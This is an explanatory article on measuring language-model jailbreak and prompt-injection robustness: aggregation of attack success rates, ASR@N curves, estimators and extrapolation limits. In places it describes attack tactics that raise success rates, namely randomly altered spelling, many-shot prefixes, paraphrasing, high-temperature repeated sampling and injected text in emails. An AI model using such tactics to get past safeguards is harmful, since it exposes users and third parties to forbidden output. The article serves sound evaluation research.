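# Worst-case robustness numbers computed over a portfolio of attacks: what they measure and how far they extrapolate

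## What a worst-case robustness number counts

Developers train most large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but the refusals sometimes fail. To learn how often, evaluators attack a model, usually with several methods and many tries, and report the share of forbidden goals they reached. This share is a worst-case robustness number. It describes how the model does against a person who keeps trying until something works, whereas an ordinary test score describes how it does on typical input. The same set of test results can yield 10% or 80%, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

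The attacks fall into two families, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get round the restrictions on its output. Prompt injection exploits the way applications join trusted instructions and untrusted text into one prompt, so that the untrusted text can override the instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in an email, a web page or a code file, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) reads it while working for the user.

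In both kinds of test, a behaviour is one harmful goal in the test set, such as a forbidden request. Papers also call it a goal, a query or an intent. A strategy is one attack method with its settings fixed, such as a role-play template or a search in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. The portfolio is the set of strategies that an evaluator tries. An attempt is one run of a strategy against the model on one behaviour. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

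A single attempt can involve many answers from the target model. In experiments on small open models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one run of a rewriting strategy drew up to 25 answers from the target, while one run of a fictional-story template drew only one.

### The table behind the number

The raw results form a three-dimensional table indexed by behaviour, strategy and attempt. Let $y_{ijk} = 1$ if attempt $k$ with strategy $j$ broke behaviour $i$, and 0 if it failed. A hypothetical evaluation with five behaviours, three strategies and four attempts per behaviour-strategy pair has 60 entries. Each cell below shows the results of one pair's four attempts in order.

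| Behaviour | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 2 | 0010 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 3 | 0000 | 0100 | 0000 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0001 | 1000 |
| 5 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |

An evaluator can summarise the table by counting attempts or behaviours. An attack success rate (ASR) normally counts behaviours, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining attempts. ASR@N counts a behaviour as broken if at least one of N attempts succeeds. With $n$ behaviours, $m$ strategies and $N$ attempts per cell, the usual summaries are these.

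| Summary | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, pooled over everything | $\frac{1}{nmN}\sum_{i,j,k} y_{ijk}$ | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| ASR@N of strategy $j$ | $A_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_k y_{ijk}$ | A 40%, B 40%, C 20% |
| Mean over strategies | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j A_j$ | 33% |
| Best single strategy | $\max_j A_j$ | 40% |
| Union coverage | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{j,k} y_{ijk}$ | 4 of 5, or 80% |

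When every cell holds the same number of attempts, the pooled rate is at most the mean over strategies, which is at most the best single strategy's rate, which is at most the union coverage. The last two differ only in when the evaluator takes the maximum. For the best-strategy figure, the evaluator averages each strategy's results over behaviours and then takes the highest average. This describes an attacker who must use one method for every target. For union coverage, the evaluator takes the best result for each behaviour and then averages, which describes an attacker who can choose a method for each target separately.

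The union also uses more attempts. In the invented table it makes twelve on every behaviour, against four for strategy A alone, so some of its lead might vanish if A had twelve too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the limiting case in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a portfolio consists of the same unmodified prompt repeated K times, its union coverage equals ASR@K. A union figure reported without an attempt count therefore mixes the effect of using varied strategies with the effect of making more attempts.

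Budgets can even decide which attack looks stronger. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first measured 64% for the rewriting strategy and 32% for the story template. They then allowed each at most five candidate answers, and the rewriting strategy scored 16% while the template scored 66%. (The change also cut the rewriting strategy from five parallel searches to one, so the answer limit alone may not explain the reversal.)

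Real tables also have missing entries, because many evaluators stop attacking a behaviour once it breaks. This doesn't affect ASR@N, which needs only one success per behaviour, but it lowers the pooled rate, because easily broken behaviours contribute far fewer attempts than resistant ones.

### How far the summaries differ in practice

The security company Gray Swan held a public competition in indirect prompt injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of 37 target behaviours that participants elicited at least once. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, and participants elicited 13 of the behaviours (35.1%). For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of about 19,600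 attempts succeeded, and participants elicited all 37. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the first measure and almost three times as vulnerable by the second.

Both ratios have limits as measures of robustness. The share of behaviours cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot distinguish between models weak enough to reach that limit. Participants moved freely between models and scenarios, so the pooled rate depends on where they focused their effort. Its denominator also counts every conversation as an attempt, although the judges scored only the quarter or so that participants chose to submit.

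A pooled rate can also understate the worst case because ineffective attacks lower it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful prompts, first sent plainly and then under a range of published jailbreak techniques. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the larger systems gave unsafe answers less often. The paper offers several possible reasons, including that a system may recognise the look of a jailbreak and refuse because of it. A union, which counts a prompt as a failure if any attack in the portfolio succeeds, cannot fall below the plain-request rate, apart from chance variation, as long as the portfolio includes the plain request.

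The gap between the best strategy and the union of strategies also appears in real data. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried three prompt templates for one rewriting search on the open model Mistral-7B. At the deepest setting, the templates broke 59% of the behaviours on average and the best one broke 69%, but 88% were broken by at least one of the three. The size of the gap depends on how much the strategies overlap in the behaviours they break.

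Papers call nearly all of these quantities "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the phrase is misleading, since most such rates count goals met and not attacks that succeed. They also found "Top-1" used for a union-style figure in one paper and for the best single strategy in another. Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival that searches for adversarial suffixes. The 89% came from 392 answers per prompt (49 sampling configurations, eight answers each), from which a scoring model chose the most promising for the judge, while the 31% came from one answer per prompt. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of meeting the attacker's goal, the probability that at least one of 392 answers meets it is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, about 98%.

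Chouldechova and colleagues explain the fault in statistical terms. A reported number is an estimate of a true quantity, called the estimand. Here one number estimates how often a single answer does harm, and the other estimates how often at least one of 392 answers does. Because these estimands differ, subtracting one number from the other doesn't show which method is stronger, and a larger sample would not help.

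### Attack bundling

The distinction between the best strategy and the union predates jailbreaks. In 2018 researchers were testing image classifiers against adversarial examples, pictures that an attacker alters slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Papers typically listed the error rate under each of several attacks and took the highest. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a note on a software library for such tests, used two pictures to show what goes wrong with this method.

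In a test set of two pictures, suppose attack 1 fools the classifier only on the first and attack 2 only on the second. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, so the highest rate for any single attack is 50%. An attacker who tries both on each picture and keeps whichever works gets the error rate for the union of the attacks, which is 100%. Goodfellow called this procedure attack bundling.

The best single attack's success rate can fall below the portfolio's by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose there are $n$ pictures and $n$ attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on exactly one picture, a different one for each attack. The best attack scores $1/n$, while the portfolio scores 100%. With a thousand attacks, the old method of reporting only the best attack's score would give the classifier an error rate of 0.1%, even though an attacker could defeat it on every picture.

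Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks on one target and see which of them worked. Goodfellow listed situations where this assumption fails. A service may ban the attacker's account for experimenting, or the attacker may have time for only one try. The model may also be random, so an input that worked in testing can fail in the actual attack.

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. Union coverage and ASR@N count a behaviour as broken after a single success, so they don't measure how reliably anyone can break it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful injections against the same models, many failed. One success is enough for a user who wants a single forbidden document. But an injection planted in a stranger's inbox may be read only once, so the success rate of one well-chosen attack is a better estimate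 of that attacker's chances than union coverage.

### A lower bound on attack, an upper bound on robustness

Suppose a portfolio breaks 40% of the behaviours. The best possible attacker with the same access and at least the same number of tries could run the identical portfolio, and so would break at least 40%. That attacker may also know something better. In symbols, let $u_i$ be the chance that the portfolio breaks behaviour $i$, and let $v_i$ be the highest chance that any permitted plan of attack could achieve. Running the portfolio is itself a permitted plan, so $u_i \le v_i$ for every behaviour, and

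$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i .$$

Union coverage estimates the left side, which is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. Measured robustness (one minus the success rate) is therefore an upper bound on true robustness.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) develops the argument for image classifiers. The true adversarial risk is the worst loss over all permitted alterations of each picture, averaged over pictures. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly, so testers use a particular attack instead, which underestimates the risk. The paper calls the difference the model's *obscurity* to that attack, since it comes from weaknesses the attack fails to find.

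A defence can score well almost entirely because the attacks used to test it miss its weaknesses. On a standard set of small images, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under its original tests, while a rival method, adversarial training, kept 47%. Stronger attacks cut PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but caused no similar drop for adversarial training, so the weaker tests had ranked the two defences in the wrong order. Comparing two models by their attack success rates can therefore mislead, because even if both rates are sound lower bounds, the model with the lower rate may be easier to break.

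The inequality holds for true successes, but an evaluator observes only what the judge marks as success. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times and counted the requests with at least one success. The share was 100% when a program checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% when a trained classifier judged the answers, and 50% when a language model judged them using a scoring guide. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The 100% is not a lower bound on the share of requests for which an attacker could get a usable answer, because some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent. Chance also weakens the bound, since with 50 requests the result could easily be lower on a new set or in a second run.

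Some evaluators describe their figures as upper bounds. Dziemian and colleagues do so because their participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew the exact action they had to provoke, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. This is a fair reason to expect equally skilled attackers who know less to succeed less often, but a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could still exceed the reported rates. NIST warns that current evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck".

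### Three kinds of extrapolation

A lower bound alone is not very informative. People who cite a robustness number usually want to draw conclusions about attacks that nobody ran, and they can extrapolate from the test in three directions.

One extrapolation is to more attempts, with the same strategies and behaviours but a larger N. In the table, this means longer strings of zeros and ones in each cell. If the attacker repeats a fixed strategy, the new attempts come from the same process as the old ones. Each behaviour then has its own per-attempt success probability $p$, and the growth of ASR@N depends on how $p$ is spread across the behaviours. Statistical methods can support this extrapolation, though less reliably for strategies that learn from their earlier failures.

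Extrapolating to more strategies of the same kind adds columns to the table. It requires the untested strategies to resemble the tested ones, roughly as if both came from one pool. Evaluators seldom choose their portfolios at random, though. The MLCommons team chose attacks to cover the categories in a taxonomy of published techniques and invented none of its own. Results from such a portfolio may be evidence about the next published jailbreak in a familiar category, but they are much weaker evidence about a technique that fits none of the categories.

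The remaining extrapolation is to a stronger adversary, especially an adaptive attacker, who studies the particular defence and designs an attack to defeat it. This attacker also adds a column to the table, but picks it because it works. The table doesn't record how hard anyone searched for such a column, or whether the people who filled it in had looked at the defence. PixelDefend's 75% accurately recorded the results of the attacks in its original tests, and repeating those attacks probably would not have revealed the figure below 10%.

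## How success grows with repeated attempts

If an attacker repeats a fixed strategy against one behaviour, and each attempt independently has probability $p$ of breaking it, then all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p = 0.01$, a single attempt fails 99% of the time, but 90 attempts break the behaviour about 60% of the time, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

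A test set holds many behaviours, and $p$ differs between them. The mixing distribution describes how $p$ is spread across the set, and averaging over it gives the success rate for the whole set:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1-(1-p)^N\,\right]$$

The right-hand side is the mean of $p$ when $N = 1$, but at larger $N$ it also depends on the rest of the distribution of $p$.

The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same across attempts and that no attempt influences another. Resending a prompt or sending a fresh random variation of it meets both conditions. Successive prompts in a search that rewrites its prompt after each refusal don't meet them, but complete runs of that search do if each one starts from scratch. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat an attempt as one pass in which the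 attacker writes a prompt, the model answers and the judge rules on the answer. On this definition, $p$ depends on the attacker, the model and the judge together, and changing any of them changes the curve.

### Test sets with the same average

Three invented test sets of 100 behaviours each have a mean $p$ of 0.1. In the even set, every behaviour has $p = 0.1$. In the split set, ten behaviours have $p = 0.91$ and the other ninety have $p = 0.01$. In the all-or-nothing set, ten behaviours break every time and the other ninety never do. A test with one attempt per behaviour therefore gives about 10% for each set.

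| Test set | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Split | 10% | 19% | 46% | 100% |
| All-or-nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The effect of the spread is already visible at two attempts. Expanding the formula with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\text{ASR@}2 = 2\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2 ,$$

so for a given mean, more variance means fewer broken behaviours. The reason is that successes pile up on the easy behaviours, where a second success adds nothing. For any $N$, the curve $1-(1-p)^N$ bends downwards as $p$ rises, and it follows that

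$$\mu \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-\mu)^N .$$

The all-or-nothing set is at the lower limit and the even set is at the upper one. With a mean of 10% and 50 attempts, the limits are 10% and 99.5%, so ASR@1 alone is nearly useless for predicting ASR@50.

At large $N$, ASR@N depends mainly on how many behaviours have a $p$ close to zero. It is roughly the share of behaviours whose $p$ exceeds $1/N$, because a behaviour with $p$ well above $1/N$ almost certainly breaks within $N$ attempts, and one with $p$ well below $1/N$ almost certainly survives. At exactly $1/N$, the chance of breaking is about 63%. The split and all-or-nothing sets differ mainly in their ninety hard behaviours, which have a $p$ of 0.01 in the split set and zero in the all-or-nothing set. After a thousand attempts, ASR is 100% on the split set and 10% on the all-or-nothing set.

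An evaluator can also use the opposite rule and require every attempt to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes this as a measure of consistency. If the attempts are independent, $k$ of them all succeed with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^k]$, and spread in $p$ raises this score. At $k = 10$ the all-or-nothing set still scores 10%, while the even set scores practically zero. In the paper's tests, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered a rewriting attack's score from 96% to 80%, but the drop came from randomness in the judge.

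### Ten thousand variations of a request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how ASR@N grows on commercial models. The attack randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends it and checks the answer, repeating until an answer is harmful or the budget runs out. The paper used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 variations of each. The temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was 1. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people then reviewed every answer it flagged. The reviewers counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete.

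With 10,000 variations, the attack broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain words had worked for one of the 159 requests (0.6%) on Claude and none on Gemini. Hughes and colleagues restated the 89% and 78% figures in the 2025 conference version and reported similar success against OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Newer models have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are no guide to current ones.

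The rise from 0.6% to 78% reflects both more attempts and altered wording. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without altering it. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered versions of each request succeeded for 24% of the set, 3.5 times the share for 500 unaltered copies. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was between 3.5 and 22 times as high with alterations as without. Randomness in the model's answers mattered less. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all of that randomness, lowered the success rate at 10,000 variations by between 0.7 percentage points (on Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (on Gemini 1.5 Pro).

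The study also supports the idea that $p$ is a somewhat stable property of a behaviour. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that was hard to break on one model tended to be hard on another. Correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a model with an unusual defence that interrupts harmful internal activity.

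### Ten thousand answers to a plain request

An attacker may not need to alter the request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public collection, and sent each one in its original wording to five open models. For each request, they drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 and one "greedy" answer, for which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). An automatic judge scored every answer.

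| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A conventional test with one answer per request would rate the last four models nearly equal, since they differ by at most four requests out of 313. After 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests that got a harmful answer ranges from 17.9% to 74.0%. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request. Llama's mixing distribution must therefore include more requests whose $p$ is tiny but above zero than Qwen's.

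The first column uses greedy decoding, so it doesn't measure ASR@1 as the formula defines it. Greedy decoding involves almost no chance, and a request with $p = 0.3$ at temperature 1 may well fail consistently under it. The rise from 1.6% to 74.0% therefore includes the effects of both random sampling and repetition. The judge also marked more than three million answers per model, so even a low rate of false alarms could raise the figures in the second column.

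The second column also doesn't show that the remaining requests are safe. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, every attempt failed on 82% of the requests, and the data cannot distinguish a request in this group with $p = 0.00001$ from one with $p = 0$. An attacker who made a million independent attempts at a request with $p = 0.00001$ would expect about 10 successes.

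### New wording or the same wording again

Hughes and colleagues varied the prompt and Angell and colleagues varied only the answer. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, puts both into one formula. Suppose an attacker makes $N$ random variations of a request and draws $M$ answers to each. Let $p_{b,a}$ be the chance that one answer to variation $a$ of behaviour $b$ is harmful. One variation survives all its answers with probability $(1-p_{b,a})^M$, and averaging over variations and then over behaviours gives

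$$\text{ASR@}(N,M) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\,1-\Big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[(1-p_{b,a})^M\big]\Big)^N\,\right].$$

With one answer per variation, the inner average is one minus the mean of $p_{b,a}$, so the spread of success rates across a behaviour's variations doesn't otherwise affect ASR@N. Suppose every variation of behaviour 1 works 1% of the time, while for behaviour 2 one variation in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who draws a new variation for each attempt succeeds at the same rate on both. But if the attacker picks one variation at random and keeps resending it, the attack will eventually succeed on behaviour 1 and has a 99% chance of never succeeding on behaviour 2.

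For a fixed total number of answers, using a new variation of the prompt for each answer breaks at least as many behaviours on average as sampling repeatedly from the same variations, for the same reason that spread lowered ASR@N earlier. Biroli found that sampling several answers per variation can still make better use of computing power, presumably because a model can process a prompt once and answer it many times.

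Rewording a request can greatly change an attacker's odds. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. They then estimated each version's elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimate on Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original and 0.19 for the most harmful paraphrase. An attacker who only repeated the original would need roughly 745,000 answers for an even chance of success. An attacker who picked a paraphrase at random for each attempt would need about 90, even if the other 24 never worked. This request is an extreme case, and an estimate of one in a million is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. Still, the example helps explain why random alterations do so much better than resending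 the same prompt.

A variation that has worked once doesn't work reliably when sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, and on average it succeeded 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on GPT-4o. These rates overstate how often a typical variation works, because a prompt that has already succeeded is more likely than most to be effective.

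A better strategy can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. When $p$ is small, ASR@N depends almost entirely on $Np$, so multiplying every $p$ by ten has about the same effect as making ten times as many attempts. Hughes and colleagues placed a long series of example exchanges before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. Combined with the random alterations, it cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274, as if it had raised $p$ about 22-fold.

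### Two estimands under one name

The same notation can spell out the two estimands in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. The suffix search's 31% came from one answer per request, so it estimates $\mathbb{E}[p]$. The 89% that Huang and colleagues reported for their own method came from 392 answers, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. If $p_s$ is the chance of success for a request under setting $s$, the 89% estimates approximately

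$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,1-\prod_{s=1}^{49}(1-p_s)^8\,\right].$$

The formula leaves out the scoring model that picked the answer to be judged, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this model lowered the rate only modestly. By the limits given earlier, a strategy that scores 31% on one answer could score anything from 31% to practically 100% on 392 independent answers. The suffix search produced a sequence of 500 candidate suffixes as it ran, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted a request as broken if any of 392 of those suffixes worked.

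They then asked how much of the success of Huang's method came from its sampling settings and how much from repetition. They reran it on Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 answers per request under each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

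The distribution of $p$ explains how one figure could rise while the other stayed flat. At low temperatures, many requests had a $p$ of practically zero. Raising the temperature lifted many of them slightly above zero and lowered $p$ for others, so the average success rate for a single answer barely changed. The chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose because increasing $p$ from 0 to 0.05 raises that chance from 0 to 92%, while decreasing $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves it near 100%.

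Repeating a plain request can therefore work nearly as well as the best jailbreak methods. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of one plain attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well. On Llama 2 7B Chat, at temperature 2.0, it succeeded on 83% of the 160 requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

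The 83% should be read with caution. The judge was not the one that Chu and colleagues used, and the temperature of 2.0 was higher than any in Huang's original experiments. On this smaller model the single-answer rate also rose with temperature, so repetition does not explain all of the 83%. Many of the 160 requests were also not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, complying with only one would clearly violate the policy it was meant to test. Still, if a new method cannot beat 50 plain requests, it has not been shown to gain anything from its more elaborate design.

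### Estimating the curve from limited data

So far $p$ has been treated as known. In practice an evaluator records $R$ attempts per behaviour and sees $c_i$ successes on behaviour $i$. The obvious step is to put the observed rate $c_i/R$ into the formula in place of $p$. For $n$ behaviours, this plug-in estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N}_{\text{plug-in}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{c_i}{R}\right)^N\right].$$

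The plug-in estimate goes wrong when attempts are few, because a behaviour with no recorded successes gets a $p$ of exactly zero and contributes nothing however large $N$ becomes. Suppose every behaviour has $p = 0.01$ and the evaluator records 100 attempts on each. About 37% of the behaviours will show no success, so the plug-in estimate of ASR@1,000 will be about 63%, when the true value is practically 100%. The estimate can never exceed the share of behaviours broken in the recorded attempts, even if more would break with further attempts.

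Feng and colleagues measured the error on real attacks by predicting ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request, using combinations of three attackers, two target models and two judges. The plug-in estimate missed by 12 percentage points on average. Its worst miss was on random text alterations against Llama-3.1-8B, where it predicted 65% and the true figure was 88%. Their own method is more accurate because it assumes a shape for the mixing distribution.

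When $R$ is at least $N$, there is an estimator that needs no such assumption. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced it to measure how often a model solves a programming problem at least once in $k$ tries, a quantity known as pass@k. The statistics are the same, except that there a success is welcome. In the notation used here, the estimator is

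$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N}_{\text{comb}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{R-c_i}{N}}{\binom{R}{N}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of $N$ recorded attempts that contain no success. Since the attempts are independent and interchangeable, any $N$ of them are a fair sample of what $N$ attempts would do. Averaging over all the selections uses all the data and keeps the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. With one success in ten attempts, the combinatorial estimate for five attempts is 50%, while the plug-in estimate is 41%. The plug-in estimate is too low on average, again because the curve bends downwards.

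The combinatorial estimator cannot be used when $N$ is greater than $R$, because one cannot select 1,000 attempts from 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the recorded attempts must be independent draws for the same prompt. It gives the example of a programming study that violates this condition by treating the test cases for one program as separate attempts. An evaluator who sends 50 different templates once each and records them as 50 attempts makes a similar mistake.

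The formula also fails if testing stops at the first success, because $R$ then depends on the results. If a behaviour first breaks at attempt 1,000 and testing stops there, the formula estimates a 10% chance of a success within 100 attempts, even though the first 100 all failed. For a behaviour with $p = 0.001$, the true chance of a success within 100 attempts is 9.5%, but the average estimate from records that stop at the first success is about 28%.

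The curves in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* may have this problem. Hughes and colleagues repeated each request until an attempt succeeded, then simulated other runs by resampling the recorded results in random order. For a record with one success at the end, this amounts to the same calculation. If the curves do have the problem, the reported 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 variations is probably too high. Counting the requests that succeeded within the first 100 attempts of the original runs would avoid this. The figures for 10,000 variations don't depend on the resampling. If anything, they are too low, because some runs stopped early at an apparent success that human reviewers later rejected.

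None of these calculations includes the uncertainty from the choice of behaviours. Hughes and colleagues drew their error bars from resampled attempts on the same 159 requests. If those requests are a random sample from some larger population, the 78% success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, even with unlimited attempts on each request.

Very small probabilities need a different approach, because ordinary sampling wastes nearly all its effort on refusals. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the internal activity of the target model to make it more compliant, drew $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer:

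$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

Here $P(x_j)$ is the probability of the answer under the original model, $Q(x_j)$ is its probability under the altered one, and $h(x_j)$ is 1 if the judge classifies it as harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the alteration made a thousand times likelier gets a weight of 1/1,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems.

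### When attacks change places

If two attacks have different mixing distributions, their curves can cross. Suppose attack X always breaks the same 20% of behaviours and never breaks the rest, while attack Y has a 10% chance of breaking any given behaviour on each attempt. X's success rate stays at 20%, but Y's rises from 10% after one attempt to 19% after two and 27% after three.

Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of attempts grew. They compared the random text alterations of Hughes and colleagues with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM succeeded on more of the 159 HarmBench requests on the first attempt. By the fifteenth, the random alterations had overtaken it, and the gap kept widening. The random alterations reached 83% at 200 attempts and 93% at 1,000, compared with 67% and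 75% for ADV-LLM. A test with one attempt per request would have ranked ADV-LLM as the greater threat, which is true only for an attacker who gets fewer than 15 tries.

Which attack does better also depends on the target model. Against Llama-3.1-8B with the same judge, ADV-LLM reached 100% at 1,000 attempts and the random alterations reached 98%. This version of ADV-LLM had been trained on a closely related Llama model, which may be why it failed on so few requests. The crossing at 15 attempts comes from two attacks on one model under one judge, so it doesn't show that random alterations generally do better given enough attempts.

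## What shape the curve takes and how far it can be extended

A thousand attempts on every behaviour cost a lot, so evaluators often measure a short stretch of the curve and extend it. Suppose they record $R$ attempts per behaviour and want ASR@N for an $N$ larger than $R$. Their forecast then rests partly on the recorded attempts and partly on the shape they assume for the rest of the curve. The formulas are simplest for the share of behaviours still unbroken after $N$ attempts:

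$$S(N) = 1-\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^N\right]$$

### What the data settle on their own

For one behaviour, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $N$. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a theorem of Kolmogorov's, under which $R$ independent attempts allow an unbiased estimate of a polynomial in $p$ only if its degree is at most $R$. So when $N$ exceeds $R$, the combinatorial estimator no longer works, and no other unbiased estimator exists.

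Testing more behaviours doesn't fill the gap. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves this for behaviours drawn at random from a population. With $R$ attempts on each behaviour, the shares of behaviours with each number of successes determine the first $R$ moments of the mixing distribution, which are the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^R$. ASR@N depends on the first $N$ moments, and the recorded counts generally don't determine those above the $R$-th.

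Two populations can have the same success counts after a few attempts per behaviour but very different unbroken shares after more. In one population, $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another, half the behaviours have $p \approx 0.211$ and the other half have $p \approx 0.789$. After three attempts per behaviour, both populations split evenly among zero, one, two and three successes, so even testing a million behaviours three times each could not tell them apart. Yet after 20 attempts, 4.8% of the first population remains unbroken and only 0.4% of the second. Singh and Singh built a similar pair that gives identical counts at 64 attempts. In one, the unbroken share falls as $1/(N+1)$, and in the other it eventually falls exponentially.

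Even so, the data do set limits. More attempts can only add broken behaviours, so ASR@N is at least ASR@R. For the other limit, write $(1-p)^N$ as $(1-p)^R$ raised to the power $N/R$. The average of such a power is at least the power of the average, so $S(N) \ge S(R)^{N/R}$. Together,

$$\text{ASR@}R \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-\text{ASR@}R)^{N/R}.$$

When $R = 1$, these are the limits on ASR@N derived earlier from the mean of $p$. Suppose an attack breaks 70% of behaviours in 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate could be anywhere from 70% to $1-0.3^{10}$, or about 99.999%. It stays at 70% if 70% of the behaviours break on every attempt and the rest never do, and reaches the upper limit if every behaviour has a $p$ of about 1.2%.

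Sampling error in the choice of behaviours widens the range. To account for this, Singh and Singh replace the measured $S(R)$ with the two ends of its confidence interval. If 48 of 159 behaviours survive 100 attempts, the 95% interval for $S(100)$ extends to about 38%, so the lower limit for ASR@1,000 drops to 62%.

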